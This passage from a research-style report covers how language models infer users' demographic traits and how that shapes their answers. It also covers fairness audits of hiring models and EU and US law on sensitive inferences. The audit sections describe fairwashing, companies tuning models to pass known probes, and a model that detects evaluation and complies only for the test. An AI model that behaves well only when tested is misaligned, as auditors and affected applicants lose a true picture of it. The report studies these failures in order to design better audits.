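| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 | 50.0 |
| Age | 50.5 | 52.8 | 33.3 |
| Marital status | 58.3 | 59.3 | 25.0 |
| Religion | 58.8 | 59.9 | 25.0 |
| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 73.2 | 25.0 |
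| Education | 33.0 | 59.7 | 33.3 |

Kimi inferred gender and English proficiency from the conversations more accurately than if it had always guessed the most common group. For the other five traits, always guessing the most common group would have produced fewer mistakes.

Kimi may still have learned something from the text. When 73% of users belong to one ethnic group, a reader who notices real evidence about the others can make more errors than someone who always guesses the largest group. Kimi also answered with its reasoning mode off. It might do better with reasoning on, and a newer model might also do better.

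Neplenbroek and colleagues then trained linear probes on two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B. In some of the later layers, the probes beat both baselines for almost every trait, but their scores remained low. The best were around 70 out of 100 on data with two equally large groups, and around 40 on data with all the groups in their natural proportions. Choi and colleagues' decoder similarly reached 61% for gender on PRISM. The probes were trained on labelled examples and Kimi had none, so the comparison can't show that activations reveal more than the text does.

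Models recognise a trait far more reliably when the user states it than when they have to infer it. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99.3% of the time when they stated their race, 9.7% of the time when the only clue was dialect, and less than 2% of the time when the only clue was an earlier conversation.

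Models may rely on stereotypes when they infer a trait the user hasn't stated. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, built 14,000 conversations from templates. In many of them, a simulated user mentioned foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits that people associate with a particular group. All three models in the study shifted their internal representation of the user towards the stereotyped group, particularly for gender and race. For some groups, this happened even when the user had first stated a different identity. For example, if a user said he was a man and then asked about clothing design, the model might still represent him as a woman. Steering the representation towards the stated identity counteracted the effect.

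A model can stereotype strongly and still be inaccurate about real people. The templates put up to six stereotyped items in each conversation, whereas most real conversations contain few. A stereotype can also greatly change what a model infers about a user even if it predicts that user's attributes poorly.

### Why removing names is not enough

Some privacy tools remove names, addresses and other identifying details before a message reaches a chatbot. The writing style and subject remain, and small details of style can change a probe's output. The experiment with 48 neutral messages used 520 pairs of messages that differed in one feature. Emoji affected the gender probe more than any other kind of edit. Adding a single emoji changed the probe's output in 15% of the relevant cases, always from male to female.

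Words such as "cheapest" or "five-star" changed the inferred socioeconomic status in 27% of pairs. More complex grammar tended to raise the estimated education level, by around 17% with one edit. Switching from American to British spelling had almost no effect. The main results came from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and three other open models showed nearly the same pattern.

All the gender flips went in one direction because the probe started from a strong default, giving a neutral question a 94% probability of coming from a man. A linear probe adds up evidence as log-odds, the logarithm of the odds:

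$$\text{log-odds} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

On this scale, 94% is about 2.75 and 50% is 0. The phrase "as a dad of three" raised the score by 2.75 to 5.5, which is a 99.6% probability that the writer is male. "As a mum of three" lowered it by the same amount to 0, or 50%. The two clues were therefore equally strong, although only the father's message ended with a near-certain prediction.

The messages had no real authors, so the experiment measures how sensitive the probes are, not how accurate they are. In one example, after an emoji switched the reading to female, the chatbot answered a question about staying calm during turbulence with more emphasis on anxiety and reassurance. Steering the representation back towards male removed that emphasis. A single example can't show how often replies change in this way.

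Chatbots have similar defaults when someone asks them to guess. In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked 18 models to infer the writer's traits from 212 questions that contained no demographic clues. One was about what to know before going on a cruise. GPT-4.1 and Grok-4 guessed almost every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. For most models, the guesses leaned towards male, White, urban and highly educated. Because the prompt asked for an inference, the study shows how readily models guess on request. Telling the models to abstain substantially reduced the guessing.

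Weak clues can also add up. Suppose a writer is equally likely to be a man or a woman, and the text contains ten clues that are each 1.5 times as common among women. One clue raises the probability of a woman to 60%. If the clues are independent, all ten together multiply the odds by

$$1.5^{10} \approx 58$$

which makes the probability about 98%. Real clues overlap, and some point the other way, so the true figure would be lower. But a provider may have years of a user's messages, and the PRISM results, which come from single conversations, may understate what it could infer from them.

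### Rare traits and false alarms

Suppose 2% of users have a certain illness. A readout has 90% sensitivity, meaning it flags 90% of the people who have the illness, and 90% specificity, meaning it correctly clears 90% of those who don't. Among 1,000 users, 20 have the illness, and the readout flags 18 of them. It also flags 10% of the other 980, which is 98 people. The share of flagged people who are ill is

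$$\frac{0.9 \times 20}{0.9 \times 20 + 0.1 \times 980} = \frac{18}{116} \approx 16\%$$

The developer could truthfully call this readout 90% accurate, but a readout that never flagged anyone would be 98% accurate. For half of the flags to be correct, specificity would have to rise to about 98.2%.

Readouts may be much less accurate for real users. With 70% sensitivity and specificity, roughly what the best probes achieved on PRISM-like data with two equal groups, the readout would flag 308 people, of whom 14 would have the illness. A second readout of the same messages would probably repeat many of the same mistakes, which would limit how much it helps.

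Such errors are unlikely to discourage a profiler who loses little by them. Someone selling a dubious remedy who contacted the 116 flagged people would find ill people nearly eight times as often as someone who contacted users at random, and would waste only 98 messages. An employer who rejected the same 116 people would turn away 98 applicants for an illness they don't have, and would probably never find out.

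### Measured differences in treatment

A model can treat groups differently without inferring which group anyone belongs to. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek and colleagues added questions about salaries, benefits, medicine, law and politics to the end of real conversations and compared the answers between groups. When the gap in recommended salary was statistically significant, the two groups furthest apart differed by $342 on average and $883 at most, while individual conversations could differ by as much as $20,000. On the yes/no questions, the groups furthest apart got different answers to at most two questions in 50.

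The subject of a conversation mattered more than the user's group. The figures for Gemma show the average difference between the salaries it recommended to two users:

| | Same group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same subject | $1,483 | $1,508 |
| Different subjects | $1,677 | $1,681 |

A change of subject added between $170 and $200, while a change of group added at most $25. Conversations about luxury travel led to higher salary recommendations, and those about looking for a job led to lower ones. Younger users talked about job searches more often, so they got slightly lower recommendations on average. Similarly, users in Europe and the Americas were more likely to discuss pets, which made the models more likely to recommend seeing a doctor about the same symptoms.

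The subject therefore acts as a proxy, so a model that never represents a user's age could still disadvantage young people. Telling the models to ignore the user's characteristics helped only with the political questions. Small average gaps can also matter when millions of people ask for advice, although no individual could detect a $342 gap amid the much larger variation between conversations.

These experiments limited the models' answers to a number or a single word, so the tests could not detect differences in tone or detail. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek and colleagues cite earlier work in which models gave fewer factual answers to users whose biographies indicated weaker English, less education or an origin outside the United States. They also cite evidence that models give longer and more detailed answers to users they infer to be men than to users they infer to be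 women.

Advertising provides evidence from a deployed system. In 2022, Meta removed options for targeting ads by sensitive categories such as religion, health causes and political beliefs. But its software still chooses which ads each person sees, and Chen, Tag and colleagues (2026) report in *When Ads Become Profiles* that these choices still correlate with private traits. They collected the ads that 891 Australian Facebook users had seen and gave descriptions of them to a language model. From these descriptions alone, the model inferred traits such as education and party preference better than estimates based on census data, and about as well as human judges. Targeting can therefore expose a trait to anyone who sees which ads a person receives, including the maker of a browser extension.

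### Hypothetical uses of internal readouts

These differences arose without anybody reading a chatbot's activations. In principle, a shop could use a probe to estimate each customer's socioeconomic status and have its chatbot quote higher prices to those who seem wealthy. A political campaign could choose its arguments based on each voter's inferred religion, and a company could give quicker or more careful help to customers from a favoured group. Each customer would see only their own price or answer, with nothing to compare it to.

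The closest evidence comes from steering experiments. In one, researchers set a chatbot's representation of the user's status to low, and the chatbot then said there were no direct flights to Hawaii. This shows that editing a representation can change the service a person gets. But the researchers chose the value themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that a company could infer real customers' status well enough to profit from it.

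Some newer methods combine reading and editing. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a method that compresses what a model represents about its user into a small set of numbers. Probes can read the user's inferred traits from these numbers, and an operator can change the numbers to steer the model. The 13 attributes include gender, education and how much the user trusts AI. Trust is included to study its effect on the model's safety behaviour, but a dishonest seller could use the inferred trust level to find the customers least likely to question bad advice.

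Low accuracy would limit some of these uses more than others. A shop that overestimates a customer's wealth may lose the sale, which gives it a reason to stop using the readout. A campaign that sends a voter the wrong argument loses almost nothing, so it can tolerate a readout that is often wrong. Either could also build profiles from purchase records or the text of the conversation, and how much the activations would add to those sources is a separate question.

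### Wanted personalisation and discrimination

People often want a chatbot to take account of who they are. Someone who mentions a pregnancy needs different advice about medicines, and a beginner may want a simpler explanation. An inference can help or harm, depending on how the model uses it. A model that infers from someone's grammar that they have had little schooling may help by explaining the same facts in plainer words, but if it leaves facts out, the person gets a worse answer.

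*Reading Between the Prompts* proposes that a model should remember what users state about themselves and otherwise stay neutral, even when they mention something stereotypical. This would prevent a chatbot from overriding a man's stated gender because he likes clothing design. But neutrality is hard to achieve if the model treats users as men by default, because ignoring every hint that a user is a woman may leave it answering her as a man. The rule would also exclude some inferences that users welcome, such as those used to adapt answers to their culture.

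Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, asked 18 regular ChatGPT users which inferences about themselves they would accept. The researchers' software searched each person's chat history and produced inferences about topics such as identity, relationships and goals. The participants rated 215 of these inferences on five-point scales. They were mostly curious about them, and their average comfort was 4.0, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one.

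Participants' comfort depended heavily on who would use an inference. It averaged 3.75 if the AI platform used the inference to improve conversations, 2.58 if advertisers used it to target ads, and 2.34 if an outside service used it to act on the person's behalf. They saw the platform as a partner they had chosen, and advertisers and outside services as outsiders to that agreement.

Participants were less comfortable with intrusive inferences that surprised them (an average of 1.74) than with intrusive inferences they expected (3.17). They did not always welcome accurate inferences either. They considered 23 of the 166 inferences they rated as accurate to be of little use for the system to know, and one person described a correct inference about legal records and gender identity as "a little bit of a violation". Others objected to mistakes, such as when the software treated a single request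 as a lasting habit.

The sample was small and familiar with AI, and everyone had agreed to upload their chats, so it probably left out people with stronger privacy concerns. Participants could also see each inference and trace it to the messages behind it. They wanted to correct wrong inferences and restrict who could use the accurate ones. Users could not do either if the inferences came from a hidden readout of a chatbot's activations.

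## Fairness audits when the audited company can edit the attribute

A person who gets a worse answer because of a hidden readout will rarely find out, so someone else has to check how the system treats people. The auditor may be a company employee, a firm the company hires, or an outsider such as a regulator or journalist.

### What an audit measures

Most audits compare groups. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses two common measures, the gap in selection rates and the gap in true positive rates. The second compares only the qualified people in each group.

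If a model selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the gap in selection rates is 10 points. If 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified, and the model selects 35 of those men and 21 of those women, the true positive rate is 70% for both groups and the gap in true positive rates is zero. The auditor has to decide beforehand which gap matters.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024), the city's 2023 rules require selection rates and impact ratios. An impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, so it is 0.75 for the women in the example. The rules don't require error rates, which would need a record of who was qualified.

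A third kind of test, which Karvonen and Marks used, changes only a signal of the attribute, such as the name on a résumé. Any consistent difference in decisions must come from the name. But the test covers only the signals the auditor changes. If a model penalises graduates of a women's college, and the college stays on both copies of the résumé, swapping the names won't reveal it. Comparing decisions about real applicants can reveal a gap, though it can't show whether the college or some other difference caused it.

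### How many people an audit needs

Auditors usually set the significance level at 5%, meaning a 5% risk of reporting a gap when there is none. They usually set the power at 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a gap of a stated size. If the two groups contain different people, the number needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the selection rates. Detecting a 12-point gap, such as 56% against 44%, takes about 270 people per group. Detecting a 2-point gap, such as 51% against 49%, takes about 9,800.

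Paired designs need fewer résumés because each résumé is compared with itself, so differences in qualifications cancel out. The usual test, McNemar's, uses only the pairs whose outcomes differ, as *TRIAGE* explains. Suppose a model selects 16 of 100 candidates only under a Black name and 4 only under a White name, and makes the same decision under both names for the other 80. The test statistic is (16 − 4)² / (16 + 4) = 7.2, above the 5% significance threshold of 3.84.

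If *D* is the share of pairs that disagree and *g* is the gap, the number of pairs needed is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{D} + 0.84\sqrt{D - g^2}\right)^2}{g^2}$$

Medical researchers use this formula to compare two tests on the same patients, as in *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment*. If 20% of pairs disagree, detecting a 12-point gap takes about 107 résumés. If 5% disagree, detecting a 2-point gap takes about 980, a tenth of the number needed in each group without pairing. If the two decisions on a résumé were unrelated, about half the pairs would disagree and pairing would have no advantage. The 111 résumés Karvonen and Marks used, with one pair each and a single prompt, would be enough to detect the 12-point gap but far too few for the 2-point one.

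Audits of real applicants often have too little data. *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025) found that even 500 people per group gave 80% power only for differences in AUROC of 0.1 or more, and that unequal group sizes reduced power further. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that some subgroups are so small that no disparity could be conclusive. For example, if a model rejects half of all applicants, it will reject all four members of a subgroup by chance 6% of the time, so even the worst possible result would not be significant at the 5% level.

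The New York rules add to the shortage because they bar auditors from inferring a missing race or gender. A company that never collected these data may have thousands of decisions that auditors cannot use. In that case, the rules allow test data, including synthetic applicants, but give little guidance on how to produce them.

With so little data, the starting assumption can decide the outcome. Cen and Alur compare this assumption to a legal presumption. If the auditor presumes that a model is fair, only strong evidence can overturn that, so a small sample favours the company. The company has to supply more data if the auditor instead presumes a gap above some limit, because it then needs enough to rule that gap out.

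### What each kind of access shows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines "black-box" access as access to inputs and outputs, "grey-box" as limited access to internals, and "white-box" as full access. It adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, documents and the company's own test results. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) instead uses "grey-box" for a business that has a model's logs and prompts but not its internals. Because definitions vary, an audit report should list exactly what the auditor saw.

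| Auditor's access | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Gaps between groups, and changes within pairs | Covers only the cases tested, and says little about causes |
| Explanations | Which features supposedly drove a decision | May not match how the model decided |
| Weights and activations | Whether a probe can read the attribute, and whether changing it changes decisions | Probes can miss the attribute, and a model may encode it without using it |
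| Development records | Choices that may have caused a gap | The same data and methods can produce very different models |

Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should at least have black-box access. Outputs are direct evidence about the system under audit, the same test works on any model, and the company doesn't have to reveal its weights. Earlier in 2024, Casper and colleagues had argued that no finite set of queries can guarantee how a model will behave on other inputs, and that internal access helps auditors find the cause of a problem. Cen and Alur also accept that outputs alone are sometimes not enough. Outputs are the best evidence that a model treats groups differently, while activations are more useful for finding out why and for choosing what to test next.

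Explanations are the weakest of these sources. Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or gender in the reasoning of models whose decisions depended on both. *Taming the Triangle* (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence of the opposite error, that explanations can wrongly suggest a fair model relies on a sensitive attribute. Explanations can also leak personal information about the people they describe.

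### Fairwashing and probes known in advance

A company that knows how an audit reads an attribute may pass it without changing how it treats people. Making an unfair model look fair is called fairwashing. Ferry and colleagues use the term for misleading explanations and describe a user study in which such explanations increased people's trust in a model. Verma, Manisha and Gujar also mention a statistical form.

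If a probe finds no sign of a sensitive attribute in a model, that is at best weak evidence that the attribute is absent, and it is even weaker if the company knew the probe in advance. Suppose half of all screening models use gender, and a probe detects it in 80% of those models and in none of the others. If the probe finds nothing, the chance that a model uses gender drops from 50% to 17%. Now suppose that companies know the probe, and it detects gender in only 10% of the models that use it. Finding nothing then lowers the chance only to 47%.

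A developer who relies on one probe throughout a project can, without intending to deceive anyone, end up with a model that passes that probe. Editing the attribute doesn't imply guilt either, since the edit Karvonen and Marks made reduced real gaps in hiring decisions.

### Test cases the company has not seen

A simple hiring test can miss gaps between groups that appear once the prompt includes details about the employer, so an auditor should use the company's own prompts and job descriptions. Karvonen and Marks used realistic prompts, but even these mostly lacked detailed job descriptions. They also note that if a model detects that it is being evaluated, its behaviour alone may not show whether it is unbiased or only complying for the test. Realistic cases should make a test harder to detect.

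The test cases also have to be new to the company. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, reviewed nine published methods for certifying models cryptographically and found six at least partly vulnerable when a company knows the test data beforehand. They propose that the company first commit to a model it can no longer change, and that only then the auditor draw test cases at random from the population the model will serve.

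This order makes the test cases independent of the model, so standard statistical methods apply. For example, an auditor might require an error rate of at most 5%, test 10,000 cases, and pass the model if it gets no more than 7% wrong. By the bound Luck and colleagues use, a model with a true error rate above 9% would pass less than once in 1,000 audits. They derive a similar guarantee for gaps in selection rates.

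The auditor can't safely reuse test cases once the company has seen most of them, so every audit needs fresh data. Secret tests are also hard for a company to contest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests giving companies a formal chance to correct factual errors without letting them influence the conclusions.

### Fresh probes, checked against outcomes

The same order should help with probes, although Luck and colleagues did not test any. Once the company can no longer change its model, the auditor can train several kinds of probe on texts the company has not seen, so the company could not have prepared the model for those particular probes. The auditor needs labelled examples from every group and activations that really come from the model under audit.

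The auditor then has to compare the probe's readings with the model's decisions. If a probe can detect gender, the auditor can change the encoded gender and see whether the decision on the same résumé changes. If no probe can detect it but men and women with the same résumé get different decisions, the decisions are the better evidence. Shen and colleagues found that low leakage was not associated with greater fairness, which is a good reason not to replace this comparison with a probe.

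Karvonen and Marks also explored whether internal readings could predict bias before it appeared. They used sparse autoencoders to find the features that most influenced a model's yes/no answer in a simple test. Models with more race or gender features in this group tended to show more bias in realistic tests. But they had few models and many ways to run the analysis, so they worried that the pattern might be due to chance. Their attempts to predict which anti-bias instructions would fail gave inconsistent results. Auditors may be able to use such readings to decide where to test, but not yet as a substitute for testing.

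### Whether the audited model is the deployed one

An audit describes the model that the auditor examined, while applicants deal with the model the company runs. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how large a gap could remain in use even if the deployed model agrees with every decision the auditor checked. For two equally large groups, the worst-case increase in the selection gap is

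$$\frac{N - B}{s}$$

where *s* is the size of each group, *B* is the number of decisions checked, and *N* is the number of decisions that would widen the gap if they were different. Take two groups of 1,000 people, with 500 selected from each, so that *N* is 1,000. If the auditor checks the 200 most useful decisions, the gap could still be as large as 80 points.

This bound assumes the company can freely change everything the auditor did not check. Ordinary models are less flexible, and the gaps in Verma and colleagues' experiments were much smaller. With a simple model of reoffending, checking more than about 50 people left little room for change. Larger audits always helped but did not remove the problem. Verma and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the auditor's private knowledge helped under some conditions, while public knowledge did not.

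Cryptographic commitments offer a more direct check. The company commits to a model without revealing it to the auditor, and can't change the committed model afterward. It can then prove that a given decision came from that model. For a system that edits representations, the commitment would have to cover the edits and the prompt as well as the weights, since all of them affect decisions.

A company may also have good reasons to update its model after an audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend continuous monitoring, new reviews after major changes, and audit conclusions that expire when their assumptions no longer hold.

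### Proofs that keep the model secret

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company convince an auditor that a statement about its model is true without revealing anything else about the model. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), an early system, proved individual fairness, meaning that the model treats similar people similarly. It took about four minutes per query for a network with only 130 parameters.

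*OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) checks the gap between groups of a service's real clients. Each client's query comes with a commitment, so the company can't alter its records later. The auditor then samples the answered queries, and the company proves that its committed model produced those answers and that the gap is below an agreed limit. Clients wait about a quarter of a second. For a model with 42.5 million parameters, the later proofs take just under 10 seconds per query. OATH was one of the three methods that withstood the review by Luck and colleagues, and the two papers share an author.

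Zhang and colleagues calculate a limit on the gap without individual queries, using the model's weights and summary statistics about the population, such as the difference between the groups' average incomes. Proving the limit took 343 seconds for a network with 47 million parameters. The limit holds for any data that match the summary statistics, so its reliability depends on how accurate those statistics are.

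Language models are much larger. Zhang and colleagues cite a system that takes 15 minutes to prove a single answer from a 13-billion-parameter language model. At that speed, one such system would take about 20 days to prove the answers for the 980 résumé pairs needed to detect a 2-point gap. More hardware or faster methods would shorten this, but a proof would still cover only the chosen measure. A proof of equal selection rates doesn't show whether error rates are equal, and an auditor can't check for a gap between groups without knowing which group each person belongs to.

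### Access, secrecy and privacy

Companies object that deep access could expose trade secrets, help attackers and reveal personal data. Franzese and colleagues, who share some of these concerns, argue that companies will never adopt audits that expose their models, and that sharing training data can be illegal in fields such as medicine. Cen and Alur list laws that require audits but also protect confidentiality. California's privacy law, for instance, does not require businesses to divulge trade secrets in their risk assessments.

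Casper and colleagues propose three ways to give auditors access with less risk:

- **Remote access:** auditors run their own analyses on the company's servers without being able to copy the weights.
- **Secure rooms:** auditors work on site, as international nuclear inspectors do.
- **Legal duties:** contracts and professional rules punish leaks, as in financial auditing.

Remote access needs careful design, because some internal data would let an auditor reconstruct the model's weights. Activations can also reveal traits of the people whose texts the auditor runs through the model, so the auditor has to protect the activations like the original records. Still, companies already trust their own staff with this internal data, and Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since rival developers regularly try to recruit them.

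*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) points out that most research on evading audits treats the company as the only threat, although an auditor could collude with it. Sharing the work among several auditors helps only if a dishonest one can't distort the combined result. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

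Without a legal right of access, an outside auditor depends on the company's consent. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) reports that companies are becoming more restrictive about their data and models, though some release open weights. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers that share non-public information usually do so under private contracts and can influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what is published. Their proposals concern the safety and security of the most advanced AI systems, not hiring tools in particular, but the problem of access is the same. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the first. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and they consider the third and fourth not yet feasible.

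## What the law says about inferring and processing sensitive attributes

Sensitive attributes in AI models fall under both data protection law, which limits who may collect or infer a trait, and discrimination law, which limits how an employer or a business may treat people who have it. The two can conflict, because a company that never learns its applicants' ethnicity has less to leak but can't check whether it treats them equally. Lawmakers wrote most of these rules for records and decisions, not for model activations. No court seems to have ruled yet on a probe or an edit to a model's representations, so the closest guidance comes from cases about websites, pharmacies and fire departments.

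### When an inferred trait counts as sensitive data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers any information about an identifiable person. Article 9 adds stricter rules for "special categories" of data, which nobody may process unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The categories are racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, health, sex life and sexual orientation. The four attributes that TalkTuner displays (gender, age, education and socioeconomic status) are not on the list, though the GDPR's ordinary rules still apply to them.

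In 2022, the EU Court of Justice held that data can belong to a special category if someone could deduce sensitive information from them. Case C-184/20 concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published most of each declaration online, including the name of the person's spouse or partner. A partner's name can reveal both people's sexual orientation, even though the name itself isn't sensitive.

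The judges rejected a narrower reading of Article 9 because it would weaken the protection the article exists to provide. That reading relied on a difference in wording. Article 9 covers data "revealing" ethnic origin or beliefs but data "concerning" health or sexual orientation, and "concerning" could imply a more direct link.

A year later, the court applied the same approach to Meta, which collected data about Facebook users' visits to other websites and linked it to their accounts. According to a summary by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* (2023), Article 9 applies whenever such processing can reveal a sensitive trait of the user or anyone else. In the full judgment, *Case C-252/21*, the CJEU added that it doesn't matter whether the information is correct or whether the company was trying to obtain it.

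The 2024 Lindenapotheke ruling went further on uncertain inferences, holding that orders for non-prescription medicines from an online pharmacy are health data even though the customer may be buying for someone else. *GDPR Meets Unfair Competition Law*, a commentary on the case, argues that the ruling strengthens people's protection but may have unintended consequences for companies that handle data.

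An inaccurate probe is therefore unlikely to be exempt. Under the court's reasoning, a company whose probe for a rare illness mostly flagged healthy people would be processing health data about them too.

### Probe outputs and unread activations

If a company runs an ethnicity probe on a user's messages and stores the result with the user's account, Article 9 of the GDPR almost certainly applies. It is less clear whether Article 9 applies to an activation that nobody has read.

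One argument for counting such a vector as sensitive data comes from the Meta ruling. If the vector allows ethnic origin to be revealed, storing it is already processing of sensitive data, whatever the company's aim. But this argument would also cover most ordinary text. The name on a résumé usually allows a guess at ethnic origin, so every employer that keeps résumés would need an exception under Article 9.

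The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, takes a narrower view in its guidelines on social media targeting, finalized in 2021. According to the EDPB, holding large amounts of data that could reveal a sensitive trait does not automatically trigger Article 9. The article does not apply if the platform makes no such inference and has taken measures to prevent one. Deleting activations after each reply would be one such measure, and erasing ethnicity from stored vectors might be another. This rule is more workable, but the guidelines predate all three rulings, and no court has said whether they still hold.

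Whether a stored vector is personal data may depend on who holds it. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice held that data with the names replaced by codes can be personal data for the organisation that holds the key to the codes, but not for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. A contractor who holds only text embeddings might argue that, for the contractor, they are not personal data. That argument would be weak if the contractor could reconstruct the text, as Elaasar and Lopes did with short health questions, and the text identified its writer.

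A separate question is whether a language model's weights contain personal data about people in the training texts. Hamburg's privacy regulator argued in 2024 that they do not. The EDPB was more cautious that December. Its Opinion 28/2024 treats a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if the chance of extracting those data from it, or of obtaining them through queries, is insignificant. A direction for race or gender is easier to classify, because it averages over many texts and would normally reveal nothing about any individual.

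US state laws give more weight to what a company does with an inference. In California, personal information includes inferences that a business draws to build a profile of someone. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that people can ask to see such inferences even when the business produced them itself, which would include a probe's output in a customer profile. Since 2025, California law has also stated that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems capable of outputting it. Activations could fit that description. Unlike the EU court, which held that purpose was irrelevant, California doesn't apply the right to limit the use of sensitive information if a business isn't processing it to infer a person's characteristics.

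Colorado's privacy rules define a "sensitive data inference" as an inference that a company uses to indicate a trait such as race, religion or health. The company normally needs consent, with a narrow exception for inferences whose purpose is obvious and which it deletes within 24 hours. An unread activation probably falls outside this definition because nobody has used it to indicate a trait. Washington's health privacy law expressly covers health information that an algorithm derives from other data. Colorado and most other states exclude job applicants from their general privacy laws, but California includes them.

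The EU is also considering changes to the GDPR, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they chose to keep the existing definition. They would allow some use of sensitive data in training AI models, with safeguards. During the negotiations, a paper from the presidency of the Council of the EU suggested limiting this exception to "incidental and residual processing". That wording would fit a developer whose web data happen to mention people's religion better than one who sets out to infer it. The privacy campaign group noyb objects in *AI* (2026) that the member states' position creates "massive loopholes for AI". The European Parliament had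 not agreed its own position by late October, so the existing text of the GDPR still applies.

### Processing sensitive data to find bias

The GDPR's principle of data minimisation requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for their purpose. On its own, this discourages an employer from recording anyone's ethnicity. But an auditor checking for bias may need to know the ethnicity of hundreds or thousands of applicants, and Article 9 makes ethnicity one of the hardest traits to collect. Consent may not solve this, because an applicant who wants a job may not feel free to refuse.

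The EU's AI Act of 2024 tried to resolve this conflict. It classes some AI systems as "high-risk", including those that screen job applicants, and requires their providers (the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name) to look for and correct harmful bias. Article 10(5) allowed these providers to process special categories of data for this purpose, as far as strictly necessary. They had to meet six conditions:

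1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to find and correct the bias.
2. The provider limits reuse of the data and protects them with up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation.
3. Only authorised people bound by confidentiality can see the data, and the provider documents their access.
4. No other party receives the data or has access to them.
5. The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
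6. The provider's records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not do.

Article 10(5) was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, deleted it six days earlier. A new Article 4a keeps the six conditions and extends the permission to providers of other AI systems and models, and to deployers, the organisations that use an AI system in their work. An employer that bought a screening tool can therefore test it for bias on its own applicants, and a chatbot company can check whether users of different religions get different advice. These newly covered organisations can use the permission only if the suspected bias is likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination.

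The permission was contested during the negotiations. According to the legal commentary site Mondaq, the EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor listed it among their main concerns in January 2026. SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI* reports that the member states then restored the requirement of strict necessity. The final law includes that requirement.

Article 4a has applied since 27 July 2026, but the duty to look for bias comes with the high-risk rules. The omnibus postponed those rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A provider of a hiring tool may already use sensitive data to look for bias, but the AI Act doesn't require it to look until December 2027. Article 4a creates no duty for organisations outside the high-risk rules.

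A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterward, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. This could discourage companies from fixing older systems. If adding an edit like that of Karvonen and Marks to an old hiring model counted as a significant change, a company that reduced its model's bias this way would take on all the high-risk duties, while a competitor that left its model alone would not.

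The first condition matters most for methods that locate attributes. Karvonen and Marks used synthetic texts to find race and gender directions, so a developer who can do the same would struggle to show that this step requires data about real people's ethnicity. The developer would still need data about real applicants to check how the system's decisions affect them.

The fourth condition makes outside audits difficult because an outside auditor seems to count as another party, unless a court decides that a firm working under the company's instructions does not. Cryptographic proofs would fit this condition better. The fifth condition makes repeated checks difficult. A company that deletes data on its applicants' ethnicity after correcting a bias must collect new data to find out whether the bias has returned.

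Under the omnibus, public bodies that enforce equality law can ask the authority supervising an AI system for documents they need, and that authority must get them from the company if necessary.

Gender is not a special category under the GDPR, so a developer who wants to compare men and women needs an ordinary legal basis but does not have to meet the six conditions. The AI Act excludes systems developed solely for scientific research, so university researchers who never intend to release their model probably could not use Article 4a and would have to rely on the GDPR's own exception for research.

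The United States has no general equivalent of Article 9, and many employers ask applicants to volunteer their race and sex. However, a federal rule called Regulation B bars most lenders from asking borrowers about race or sex unless the lender is testing its own compliance.

### Inferences the law bans outright

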